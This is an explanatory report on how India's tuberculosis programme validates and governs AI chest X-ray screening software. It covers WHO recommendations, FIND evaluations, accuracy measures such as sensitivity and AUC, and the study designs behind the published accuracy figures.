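# How India's public health system has validated and governed AI tuberculosis screening

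## Tuberculosis screening in India and what the software does

Tuberculosis is an infection, usually of the lungs, caused by the bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. It spreads through the air when a sick person coughs. Antibiotics cure most people who complete the treatment, but without them the disease often kills. India has more cases than any other country, and its public health system looks for them partly with chest X-rays. Because it has too few specialists to read the X-rays, it has turned to computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which reads a digital chest X-ray and gives a score for signs of tuberculosis. People with a high score go on to a laboratory test, and those with a low score may be sent home without one.

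### The burden, and the people whom symptoms miss

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its latest tuberculosis estimates on 12 November 2026. About 10.6 million people fell ill with the disease worldwide in 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Global TB Report 2026*, 2026), and a quarter of them, roughly 2.6 million, were in India. India's tuberculosis death rate fell from 28 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 18 in 2025 (IANS, *Tuberculosis deaths decline 38 pc in India since 2015*, 2026). The country still had 23% of the world's tuberculosis deaths (EconoTimes, *India Meets WHO TB Death-Reduction Goal Five Years Late*, 2026), or about 260,000.

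These estimates are less certain than they look. For deaths, WHO used a model specific to India and registration data that India has not officially submitted. For new cases, WHO is still analysing district surveillance data with Indian officials and expects to revise the trend in early 2027. Until then, the figure usually cited is the 2024 rate of 187 new cases per 100,000 people, down from 237 in 2015. *Update on TB Mukt Bharat Abhiyan* (2025), from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), cites this rate.

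Waiting for patients to come in with a cough, fever or weight loss misses many of these cases. A national prevalence survey of the general population, carried out between 2019 and 2021, had a planned sample of 500,000 people in 625 clusters. Every eligible participant answered a symptom questionnaire and had a chest X-ray, ThePrint reported. Of the people in whom laboratory tests then found the bacterium, 42.6% had no symptoms, and the questionnaire alone would have missed them, according to Science Chronicle (2025). In a later survey in Tamil Nadu, the share was 39%. Surveys in many countries between 2001 and 2017 found that about half of people with undiagnosed tuberculosis reported no symptoms, according to *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*.

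An earlier Indian effort shows how this harms a programme. Science Chronicle, citing the India TB Report 2022, says health workers screened 221 million people and found 48,329 cases, or 22 per 100,000. Estimated incidence at about that time was 199 per 100,000. The comparison is rough because incidence measures new cases over a year, while a screening round finds people who are ill when they are screened. Even so, a search aimed at vulnerable groups should have found far more cases.

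The programme now uses chest X-rays early in screening. Between 7 December 2024 and 8 November 2026, its national campaign, the TB Mukt Bharat Abhiyaan, took more than 110 million chest X-rays and ran more than 30 million molecular tests, according to the government release in Webindia123's *India makes major strides towards TB elimination* (2026). Of the 4.86 million new cases in the same count, 1.5 million had no symptoms. The X-ray figure is the number of films taken, not the number scored by software.

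A shortage of skilled radiologists in the public system is a significant obstacle to prompt diagnosis, according to *Health Technology Assessment of AI-Assisted CXR for Interpretation for Tuberculosis*, a government-commissioned study of 2023–24 by Saha, Shah and colleagues. The campaign took about 157,000 X-rays a day. At 200 films per reader per day, reading them would take nearly 800 radiologists working every day and doing nothing else.

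Radiologists also disagree with one another. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* (Nash, Kadavigere and colleagues, 2020), two radiologists read the same 60 films at a private hospital in Manipal, in southern India. They agreed very well on whether a film suggested tuberculosis, with a kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less on whether it showed consolidation, a patch of lung filled with fluid or other matter, with a kappa of 0.31.

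### One person's path through the programme

A 55-year-old man who has diabetes but no cough might attend a screening camp in his village. A technician would take his X-ray, perhaps with a portable machine, and the image would go automatically to software on a laptop at the camp or on a remote server. According to *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a 2021 guide from the UN-hosted Stop TB Partnership, the software returns a score from 0 to 1 (0 to 100 in some products), a heatmap that marks the suspicious area, and a yes-or-no classification.

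The software flags the man if his score reaches a threshold that somebody has set in advance. An X-ray alone cannot establish a diagnosis, because old scars, pneumonia and cancer can all resemble tuberculosis. He therefore coughs sputum into a cup, and a laboratory runs a nucleic acid amplification test, which copies and detects the bacterium's genetic material. Government policy is to give this confirmatory test "upfront" to everyone with presumptive tuberculosis. If the test is positive, he starts treatment, which by the government's figure succeeds in 94% of patients whose infection responds to the standard drugs.

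A negative sputum test does not rule out tuberculosis. Worldwide, 38% of the tuberculosis cases that health services report have no bacteriological confirmation, according to *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*. People with a suggestive X-ray and a negative sputum test run a high risk of confirmed disease later, and doctors can still diagnose and treat them on clinical grounds.

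A person who scores below the threshold and has no symptoms goes home without a sputum test, so nobody learns whether the software's result was correct.

The pathway also depends on laboratories keeping up with demand for tests. In 2023 India ran 19.3 million smear tests, in which a technician looks for the bacterium under a microscope, and 6.83 million molecular tests. Newslaundry's *Four times over target* (2026) takes these figures from the India TB Report 2024, the latest national report listed among the Central Tuberculosis Division's *Annual Reports*. The campaign's 30 million molecular tests in 23 months suggest that the yearly rate has more than doubled since then.

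### How an image becomes a score

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Most modern CAD software passes that grid through a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations in layers. In the usual design the first layer takes small patches of the grid, multiplies the numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results, which brings out edges and textures. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and their sums respond to larger patterns, such as a cavity near the top of a lung or fluid at its base. The last layer reduces everything to a single number, *z*, which can be of any size. A standard formula then squeezes it between 0 and 1:

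score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers set the network's weights by training it on a large collection of X-rays already labelled 1 for tuberculosis or 0 for none. They measure how far each score is from its label, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeat this many times, and then fix the weights. The network has so many layers that even its developers have trouble explaining why a given X-ray got its score. The heatmap is of limited help, because in 2021 the Stop TB Partnership found little independent evidence on how accurately these products locate abnormalities.

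The formula guarantees only that a score falls between 0 and 1. How scores spread across that range depends on the films and labels that the developers used in training, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of tuberculosis, although Nash and colleagues call the outputs "probability scores" and Saha and colleagues describe them as the algorithm's confidence. Stop TB Partnership warns that a film scoring 0.4 is not necessarily twice as likely to show tuberculosis as one scoring 0.2, and that 0.5 from one product need not mean the same as 0.5 from another, or from the previous version of the same product. With CAD4TB, a Dutch product, a threshold of 0.63 caught 95% of cases in a study in Nepal, but catching the same share in a study in Cameroon required a threshold of 0.48.

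The film also doesn't show how common tuberculosis is where the person lives. The prevalence survey found 534 cases per 100,000 people in Delhi and 115 in Kerala, according to ThePrint. Two identical films, one from each place, would get the same score, although the person from Delhi would be more likely to have tuberculosis. The score can still rank films from less to more suspicious, and a threshold turns that ranking into a decision.

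### Counting the right and wrong flags

Nash and colleagues ran version 2 of qXR, a product of the Mumbai company Qure.ai, on the X-rays of 317 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and 612 patients who had tested negative. At a threshold of 0.5, the company's suggested default for screening, their percentages work out to roughly these counts:

| | Tuberculosis | No tuberculosis | Total |
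|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 288 | 398 | 686 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 214 | 243 |
| Total | 317 | 612 | 929 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags, was 91% (288 of 317). Specificity, the share of people without tuberculosis whom it does not flag, was 35% (214 of 612). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have tuberculosis, was 42% (288 of 686). Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased specificity to 84% but cut sensitivity to 64%, so a higher threshold means fewer laboratory tests but more missed cases.

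Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table. Positive predictive value uses both columns, so it depends on what share of the group has the disease. Here a third of the patients had tuberculosis because the researchers assembled the group that way.

### Screening and triage

Programmes use the same software for both screening and triage. Screening looks for disease in people who have not come for care, such as those examined at a village camp. Triage identifies which patients who have come with symptoms need a confirmatory test.

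*A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam* reports that a large programme found confirmed tuberculosis in 2.2% of people with a cough and 0.4% of people with no symptoms. Staff had to screen 46 people with a cough to find one case, compared with 236 people with no symptoms.

If qXR were as accurate as it was at Manipal in a group of 100,000 people of whom 0.4% had tuberculosis, it would flag 364 of the 400 people with the disease and about 64,700 of those without it. Only one in 179 flagged people would have tuberculosis, and no laboratory network could handle that many false positives.

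The Vietnamese results were much better than this calculation predicts. Only 4.2% of people without symptoms had a suggestive X-ray, and of those who then took the laboratory test, 15.0% had tuberculosis. The figure was only slightly higher among people with a cough, at 17.3%, though the disease was five times as common among them. About four in ten of the symptom-free people with suggestive X-rays never took the test, so the 15.0% could be somewhat off. The likely explanation is that specificity had changed too. In Manipal, 87% of the patients without tuberculosis had some other lung condition, most often pneumonia, whereas people who feel well mostly have clear lungs, with little that could be mistaken for tuberculosis.

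The rule that positive predictive value falls as a disease becomes rarer holds only if specificity stays constant. Specificity measured in a specialist hospital can greatly underestimate the software's specificity in a village camp, and specificity measured in healthy volunteers would overestimate it in a chest clinic.

### Who does what

The Central TB Division, part of the health ministry in Delhi, runs the National TB Elimination Programme (NTEP). The states carry it out under the National Health Mission, the umbrella scheme for public health care, with tuberculosis officers at state and district level. City governments also take part. Chennai's has worked with the software company DeepTek for several years.

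The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the state research body, validates health tools and also co-developed one of the products in this field, DeepCXR. Health Technology Assessment in India (HTAIn), another government body, commissions studies of whether a technology is worth its cost. An institute in Gandhinagar carried out the study by Saha and colleagues for HTAIn. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a device.

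WHO estimates the burden of disease and issues non-binding guidelines, but it does not license products. These bodies are formally separate, but their staff work closely together. For example, staff from ICMR institutes, the Central TB Division and WHO's India office co-wrote *Recurrence of pulmonary tuberculosis in India* (Giridharan, Selvaraju et al., 2023), a paper from the national prevalence survey.

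When Saha and colleagues compiled their assessment, the commercial product qXR was being used in 25 states to read more than 60,000 chest X-rays a month, nearly 16,000 of them for tuberculosis screening. Another company, DeepTek, was deploying its product, Genki, in six districts of Tamil Nadu.

### Five claims that often run together

A CAD product can be endorsed, validated, licensed, cost-effective and monitored, and none of these implies another. "Endorsed" means endorsed by WHO, whose 2021 recommendation allows programmes to use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. "Validated" means that someone has compared the software's output with a reference standard on a particular set of X-rays. Nash and colleagues did this for qXR version 2 among patients at one private hospital, and their result may not hold for version 3 or at a village camp.

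A CDSCO licence is permission to market the device, and Saha and colleagues report that both qXR and Genki have CDSCO approval. Analysts call the software "cost-effective" based on an economic model that compares it with an alternative, which for Saha and colleagues is a person reading the same X-rays. The result depends on the prices and accuracy figures the analysts enter into the model.

"Monitored" means that somebody measures how well the software performs, and for whom, once it is in routine use. Saha and colleagues list, among Genki's features, tools for checking accuracy and bias after deployment. Such tools can reveal missed cases only if a programme runs them and also gives the confirmatory test to some of the people the software did not flag.

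## What WHO endorsement means

The phrase "WHO-endorsed" comes from a recommendation about a type of software. WHO (2021) advised that CAD programmes "may be used in place of human readers" on digital chest X-rays, for both screening and triage, among people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO advises tuberculosis screening. WHO graded the recommendation as conditional, the weaker of its two grades, and the certainty of the evidence as low. A conditional grade means the expert panel thought that the benefits probably outweigh the harms and that each country should weigh them against its own circumstances. WHO (2025) kept the same wording and the conditional grade in a guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses.

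The condition about populations matters in India because tuberculosis prevalence varies widely across the country. WHO advises screening the general public only where at least 0.5% of people have tuberculosis, according to its *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). Elsewhere it advises screening groups at higher risk, such as patients' households, people with HIV, prisoners, and poor or remote communities with little access to care. India's prevalence survey found tuberculosis in 0.53% of people in Delhi, just above that threshold, and in about 0.12% in Kerala, well below it. In Kerala, a camp that X-rayed patients' households would follow WHO's advice, but one that X-rayed everyone who came probably would not, whatever software it used.

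### The evidence on three products

By January 2020, three CAD products had a CE mark, which shows that a device meets European rules. The panel considered all three: CAD4TB version 6, qXR version 2, and Insight CXR, from the South Korean company Lunit. Three independent evaluations had tested all of them, and WHO hid the brand names from the panel, according to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*.

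In the evaluations, analysts replaced each manufacturer's threshold with one they derived from the laboratory results, at which the software would have caught 90% of people with confirmed tuberculosis. They then reported the specificity at that threshold. The analysts therefore chose the 90% sensitivity in advance rather than measuring it. A district tuberculosis officer who installs the same software at its default setting has no laboratory results to tune it with, and may get a sensitivity well above or below 90%.

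The studies used different methods, so the panel could not pool their results and compared ranges instead. The range for the software overlapped substantially with the range for human readers, and the panel concluded that there was little difference between them. This is a loose comparison, since a product can fall within the human range overall and still do worse than the readers in a particular place. But the readers in these studies may have been better than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics, in which case the comparison understated how well the software would compare with them.

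The panel judged screening and triage separately. Fewer than 5% of people in a typical screening population have tuberculosis, compared with 10–20% in triage. Screening also finds earlier disease, which can look different on an X-ray. A threshold that detects 90% of cases in a clinic may therefore detect a smaller share in a village.

All of this evidence concerned laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. WHO cautions that the recommendation may not extend to tuberculosis that doctors diagnose without a positive test, or to disease outside the lungs. The recommendation covers chest X-rays taken from the front or back, but not from the side.

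### From three products to six

The 2021 recommendation also applied to any other brand that an outside validation showed to be no worse than the original three. By 2024 this rule was hard to apply because the three companies had released new versions and many new brands had come on the market. WHO therefore invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation, according to the announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

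The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, ran the tests on its validation platform. According to a diagram in The Global Fund's *The TB Quarterly Update* (2024), FIND installs each product in a closed computing environment and runs it on separate libraries of screening films, triage films and "error" images. It then compares the product's scores with clinical and laboratory results, using the same analysis for every product, and reports to policy makers and regulators. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) puts the platform's collection at almost 20,000 X-rays from five WHO regions. FIND does not share the X-rays with developers, who could otherwise train their software on the films used to test it.

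WHO's technical advisory group on tuberculosis diagnostics reviewed FIND's results in January 2025. In June WHO announced that six products met its performance standards for people aged 15 and over. Three were the original products, CAD4TB, qXR and Insight CXR. *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the three new ones as DrAid, from VinBrain in Vietnam; Genki, from DeepTek in Pune; and InferRead DR Chest, from Infervision. Two of the six, qXR and Genki, are Indian.

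WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), has separate chapters for the results of community screening and screening in health facilities, so a buyer can check the one that matches the planned use. DeepTek's product met the standard in both settings, according to BioSpectrum India's *DeepTek AI solution gains WHO recommendation in global fight against TB* (2025).

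That headline is stronger than WHO's own wording. The policy statement carries a disclaimer that naming a product does not mean WHO recommends it over similar products it does not name. WHO prints the same disclaimer in other publications, but it fits this case well. WHO found that six products had performed well enough on FIND's films. It did not rank them for India or compare their prices.

Indian programmes did not wait for WHO's list. Tamil Nadu had Genki at least a year before WHO named it. This did not necessarily go against WHO's advice, because the 2021 recommendation allowed other brands with good outside validation, and Codlin and colleagues cite several independent evaluations of Genki.

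### The accuracy targets

WHO also publishes target product profiles, which describe the features it would like future tests to have. Their main readers are developers and research funders. In 2014 WHO set a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a triage test, and researchers have used these figures as a pass mark for CAD software ever since. *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding* (Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way in Tamil Nadu. Some of its authors work for DeepTek.

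If 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them have tuberculosis, a test that just meets the 2014 target flags 90 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900, so one flagged patient in four has the disease. In a community where only 10 people in 1,000 have it, the same test flags 9 of them and 297 others, so one flagged person in 34 has the disease.

WHO (2025) published new targets in August 2025, with more attention to communities like the second one. Modellers worked backwards from two requirements. At least 5% of the people sent for a confirmatory test should have tuberculosis, and screening and confirmatory testing together should find at least 60% of all cases. Three kinds of test came close enough for WHO to set targets for them:

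| Kind of test | Minimum, for prevalence down to 1% | Optimum, for prevalence down to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone, finds most cases | 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
| Used with another screening test | 90% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
| Used alone in places that are hard to reach | 60% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 70% sensitivity, 98% specificity |

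The last kind misses many cases, and at its minimum the whole process would find only half of them. WHO accepts this if the test is cheap and simple enough to reach people nobody screens now.

The 5% requirement exists because confirmatory tests also produce false positives, which make up a larger share of diagnoses when few of the people tested are ill. WHO illustrates this with 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis. If the screening test meets the minimum in the top row, about 200 of them go on to laboratory testing. Twelve receive a diagnosis but only eight have the disease, so even a programme that meets the target would treat some healthy people.

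The 2025 profiles also drop the word "triage" and treat the practice as screening in a group where tuberculosis is more common. They add that anyone with signs or symptoms of the disease should go straight to a diagnostic test without being screened first. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 recommendation, which allows software to triage patients. India's policy of giving everyone with presumptive tuberculosis an upfront molecular test is closer to the 2025 position. Under that policy, a patient with a cough should get the test even if the software gives a low score.

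WHO calls these criteria "indicative rather than absolute", and it does not plan a separate profile for CAD software. The advisory group also finished its review seven months before the new targets came out. A product's place on the June list therefore does not prove that it meets the August targets.

### Recommendation, evaluation and prequalification

The 2021 recommendation concerns whether a programme may reasonably use this class of software to read chest X-rays. The 2025 evaluation measures how accurately particular products read a particular set of films. WHO prequalification is a third process, which examines the company as well as the product. Assessors review the company's quality controls, cybersecurity, incident reports and update plans, and WHO can remove a product that later fails an audit.

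WHO makes similar distinctions for laboratory tests. It recommends classes of tuberculosis test and names the products that belong to each. WHO's *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers* says that, after 31 December 2026, molecular tests endorsed before prequalification was available will need both a recommendation and prequalification before United Nations agencies can buy them. This deadline does not apply to CAD software.

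In February 2024, WHO circulated a draft prequalification specification for CAD software (WHO, 2024). It covers only products that replace a human reader, meaning that they make the radiologist's decision about the film. A trained radiographer still takes the X-ray and checks its quality. Products that only assist radiologists could not be prequalified under the draft, though a hospital might reasonably buy one.

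Under the draft, companies should provide much more evidence than most published studies contain. A screening study in a population where 2% of people have tuberculosis should include more than 15,350 participants, and a triage study at 10% prevalence should include more than 3,100. The X-rays should come from at least two WHO regions, and the company should compare its software with at least three radiologists. It should also report results for groups such as people with HIV, low body weight or previous tuberculosis. Studies need a reference standard for who has the disease, because agreement with radiologists is not enough.

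Even so, WHO does not require companies seeking prequalification to show clinical utility, meaning that using the software leads to better care. It assigns those studies to health ministries and programme managers. It also states that its technical specifications are not designed for procurement. An Indian state could not simply copy them into a tender, because they don't cover how many X-rays the state expects to take, what its laboratories can handle or who will repair laptops in remote districts.

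### Four hard cases

The most common difficulty arises when a company releases a new version of a listed product. WHO's 2021 evidence on qXR came from version 2, but Codlin and colleagues describe screening teams in Ho Chi Minh City that were using version 3 by July 2022. An update can change what a given score means, so version 2's results do not automatically apply to version 3. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a WHO co-author, calls for programmes to track versions and check performance again after any substantial update. The draft specification is stricter, requiring a marketing authorisation for the exact version submitted and an explanation from any company that relies on tests of an older version of why they still apply. A programme that buys "qXR" or "Genki" because the name is on the list should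 therefore ask which version FIND tested and which one the company will install.

WHO does not recommend the software for children under 15. Nguyen and colleagues explain that tuberculosis in children often shows up as swollen lymph nodes or faint changes in the lung, and less often as the cavities common in adults. *Evaluation of AI-based computer-aided detection* (2026), a study presented at a conference of the research centre Epicentre, compared software with expert radiologists on children's films from four African countries. It reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a film the experts read as tuberculosis scores higher than one they did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.68 in Guinea to 0.87 in Uganda, and the study concluded that the software was "not yet ready for clinical use" in children. Yet the BioSpectrum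 India article on DeepTek's WHO recommendation also promotes the product's ability to read X-rays of children aged four and above. The product may have that ability, but WHO's recommendation does not cover its use in children under 15.

Many clinics still keep X-rays on film, and Genki can read phone photographs of these films. In 2021 WHO said it did not know whether its recommendation applied to analogue films. The draft specification accepts only the standard digital format for medical images, partly because the compression in ordinary photo files can destroy detail.

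Codlin and colleagues tested the feature with digital X-rays of 1,466 adults in Ho Chi Minh City, which they printed on film and photographed with a phone. With the threshold adjusted to catch about 91% of cases, specificity was 89% on the digital files and 81% on the photographs. That difference amounts to about 115 more false positives among the 1,408 people without tuberculosis. Both results exceeded the new minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

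The study's design favored the software. The photographers used a tripod and a light box in a darkened room, and every print started as a good digital image. People whose X-rays were read as normal by both a radiologist and qXR did not get a laboratory test, so any case that both missed counted as healthy. This would tend to make Genki's sensitivity look too high. The study is a good reason to try the feature on old films in an Indian clinic, but it cannot replace that trial.

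DeepCXR, the tool that ICMR co-developed, is not among the six. Its absence alone does not show that it performs badly. WHO assessed products that manufacturers had submitted, so a tool may be missing because nobody submitted it, it was not ready in time or it did not meet the standard. The 2021 recommendation also covers any unlisted product that performs as well as the original three in outside validation, but the people who want to use it must show that it does. Testing by a developer is not outside validation, even when the developer is a respected public institution.

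### The list and local testing

The best argument for relying on WHO's list is that few health systems could repeat the work behind it. The draft specification's screening study, with 15,350 people and a prevalence of 2%, would include about 307 people with tuberculosis. Researchers in Delhi would have to test about 58,000 people to find as many at the survey's rate of 0.53%, including everyone the software did not flag. FIND has also tested all the products on the same films, which the developers could not access. If each Indian state relied on whatever study a company supplied, it would be comparing results from different patients, machines and laboratories, and small companies with good software might never be considered.

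But the list cannot supply a threshold for a particular district. Accuracy can vary between settings even at the same threshold, so WHO released an online calibration tool with the 2021 recommendation, according to Morton's *WHO recommends CAD with chest x-rays to fight tuberculosis*. WHO still recommends local studies to set the threshold, as Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) note in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. Scars from earlier tuberculosis can raise the number of false flags, for instance, so a district with many former patients may need a different setting. *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB* describes a local study in Delhi, where researchers tested seven products on local patients before deployment.

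These arguments support different decisions. An Indian state can reasonably use the list to choose which products to consider, then run the chosen version on its own films before fixing the threshold. A few thousand X-rays from ordinary camps would be enough to measure fairly precisely, without laboratory work, how many people the software flags at each setting, and so how many confirmatory tests to expect. Local sensitivity is much harder to estimate precisely. The study by Codlin and colleagues included 58 people with tuberculosis, and its sensitivity estimate of 91% had a margin of 81% to 97%. A local study of that size could reveal a badly chosen threshold, but it could not distinguish a product that catches 85% of cases from one that catches 92%.

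## What counts as validation: reference standards, populations and independence

Several teams have measured the area under the curve (AUC) for Qure.ai's qXR, where 1 is a perfect result. The software scored 0.81 at a private hospital in Manipal, 0.88 among adults at clinics in Delhi and 0.95 on films from Bihar. Each result is a validation, and the company could truthfully cite any of them. To interpret them, a buyer needs to know what reference standard the researchers used, whose X-rays they tested, which version of the software they ran, and who the researchers were.

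### Area under the curve

The AUC is the share of pairs in which a patient with tuberculosis scores higher than a patient without it, counting ties as half. Suppose three patients with tuberculosis score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four patients without it score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient in the first group with each in the second gives 12 pairs. The patient with tuberculosis scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83.

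The curve itself is a graph of sensitivity against the share of people without tuberculosis whom the software flags by mistake, which is 1 minus specificity. Each threshold gives one point. As the threshold comes down, both shares rise, so the points climb from the bottom left corner to the top right. Nash and colleagues, who tested version 2 of qXR at Manipal against laboratory results, published six of them:

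| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.818 | 71% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 84% |

The area under straight lines joining these points to each other and to the two corners is about 0.79. The full curve runs slightly above those lines, which raises the area to the published figure of 0.81.

The study's best-known result, 71% sensitivity and 80% specificity, comes from a threshold of 0.818. Nash and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the results, because it gave the highest sum of the two percentages. A clinic could not have known in advance to use it. The sum also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, whereas a programme concerned about missing cases would give sensitivity more weight. At 90% sensitivity, specificity was 42%, far below WHO's 2014 triage target of 70%.

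AUC is popular because it needs no threshold, so researchers can compare products whose scores mean different things. It also doesn't depend on how common tuberculosis is, as long as the kinds of patients with and without the disease stay the same. But it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no programme would use, so two products with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the threshold a clinic uses.

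### Laboratory results and radiologists' readings

The 0.95 comes from *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (2024), a study of 1,278 patients in Bihar. The records contained no laboratory results, so the researchers compared qXR version 3.2 with the majority opinion of three radiologists. At Manipal, researchers compared qXR with laboratory tests for the bacterium. Because the reference standards differ, the two figures can't show whether version 3.2 is better than version 2.

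Radiologists and software read the same X-ray, so the same shadow can mislead both. The radiologists at Manipal detected 56% of the laboratory-confirmed cases, with a specificity of 80%. Software that copied their readings perfectly would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100% under a radiological reference standard, but it would miss 44% of the patients whose samples contained the bacterium. Good software can also score badly under a radiological standard. qXR detected 71% of the confirmed cases at the same 80% specificity, but if the radiologists' readings had been the reference standard, every case it found that they had missed would have counted as a false positive.

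The Bihar researchers were careful to report "positive percent agreement" of 92% and "negative percent agreement" of 82%. These are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but the terms indicate that the comparison is with radiologists' opinions. Those opinions were not very reliable. Two radiologists each read every X-ray twice, once as a digital file and once as a photograph, and the four readings did not all match for 36.5% of patients, so a third radiologist had to read those patients' images too.

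An AI tool's agreement with radiologists can be only slightly higher than its accuracy against a laboratory test. In *Beyond accuracy*, an Indonesian study of CAD4TB, the AUC was 0.79 against one radiologist, 0.81 against another and 0.78 against sputum microscopy. Microscopy is itself a weak standard because it misses patients who cough up few bacteria.

At Manipal, 40% of the tuberculosis patients had a positive smear but no positive result from a molecular test or culture. A smear is a weaker test because it can also pick up related bacteria that do not cause tuberculosis. When Nash and colleagues removed these patients, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.79, so relying on smears had not distorted the result much. The study left out 51 people whom doctors had treated for tuberculosis after negative laboratory results. Such patients are a large part of any tuberculosis programme's work, and the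 study can't show how well the software finds them.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure in screening programmes, because they rarely give a laboratory test to people with low scores. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues asked for sputum only from people who scored above 0.1 on qXR version 3.2. In an early version of their analysis, 43,886 of the 52,835 people screened had lower scores. Among those with higher scores and a valid test, 5.3% had tuberculosis, which suggests about 474 cases in the whole high-scoring group. If 0.1% of the low scorers also had the disease, the screening missed about 44 cases and its sensitivity was about 92%. If 0.3% did, it missed about 132 and its sensitivity was only 78%. Because the result depends so much on the assumed rate of disease in the untested group, Sung and colleagues reported accuracy under several assumptions.

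### Whose X-rays

A case-control study, the easiest kind to assemble, recruits some people who have tuberculosis and, separately, some who do not. Researchers then don't have to test tens of thousands of people to find a few hundred cases, but the design can make the test look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients tend to be the "sickest of the sick" and the comparison group very healthy, so the study leaves out the harder cases in between.

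The AUC example with seven patients shows how large the effect can be. The patient without tuberculosis who scored 0.8 might have an old scar on his lung. If the researchers had recruited only people with clear lungs for the group without tuberculosis, he would have been left out, all nine remaining pairs would be in the right order, and the AUC would rise from 0.83 to 1 without any change to the software.

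The same article cites a review of 184 accuracy studies, by Lijmer and colleagues, in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio divides the odds of a positive result in people with the disease by the odds in people without it, so tripling it does not triple sensitivity. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would instead appear to have about 87% of each.

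The Manipal study was also case-control, but it probably understates the specificity to expect at a village camp, because most of its comparison group had other lung diseases. It may overstate sensitivity there, because 69% of its cases had a positive smear, a sign of many bacteria and usually of more advanced disease. A buyer who knew only that the study was case-control would expect it to overstate both figures.

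For *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB*, a preprint, researchers in Delhi took some X-rays from past records, using a case-control design, and collected the others prospectively. All the patients had presumptive tuberculosis and attended peripheral health institutes, the small public facilities where the programme would use the software for triage. Of the 1,245 adults, 315 had tuberculosis according to laboratory tests. qXR version 3 had an AUC of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.85 to 0.90) and did as well as the radiologist. CAD4TB, Insight CXR, DrAid and Genki all reached at least 0.80. InferRead DR Chest and Radify Chest did less well, and Radify Chest is the only one of the seven products that is not on WHO's list.

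For a Delhi official choosing software for those clinics, this is better evidence than the Manipal study because it covers the right city, the right kind of facility and a newer version. It is much less useful for judging camps for people without symptoms, and a quarter of the adults had tuberculosis, a far larger share than there would be at any camp.

The best test of screening in communities comes from South Africa. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) pooled five studies that had looked for tuberculosis outside clinics. They ran CAD4TB version 7 on X-rays from 501 people with laboratory-confirmed disease and 938 without. The overall AUC was 0.83. At 90% sensitivity, specificity was 45%, so the software would flag more than half of the people who did not have tuberculosis. The AUC was lower in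 people without symptoms (0.79) than in people with symptoms (0.85).

This was also a case-control study, but cases and controls came from the same screening rounds, which removes much of the bias that usually inflates accuracy in such studies. The study may even have understated the software's accuracy, because it included only people with a sputum result, and the original teams mostly took sputum from people who had symptoms, a risk factor such as HIV, or an abnormal X-ray. Of the 20,770 people who qualified on one of these grounds, 55% had an abnormal X-ray. People with clear lungs, who are the easiest to classify correctly, were therefore scarcer in the study than in the communities it came from. HIV is also much more common in those communities than in India. The gap between people with and without symptoms is harder to explain by these factors, and it matters for a campaign that X-rays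 people who feel well.

### The seven-country comparison

Comparing results from Manipal, Delhi and South Africa is not a fair way to rank products, because the patients differ. For a fair ranking, every product must read the same films. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products this way, using films from 3,901 adults who had coughed for at least two weeks and had come to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam.

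The reference standard was stricter than at Manipal. Each participant provided up to three sputum samples for a molecular test and for culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium. A person counted as free of tuberculosis only after a negative molecular test and at least two negative cultures. The team left out 308 people whose status was missing or unclear.

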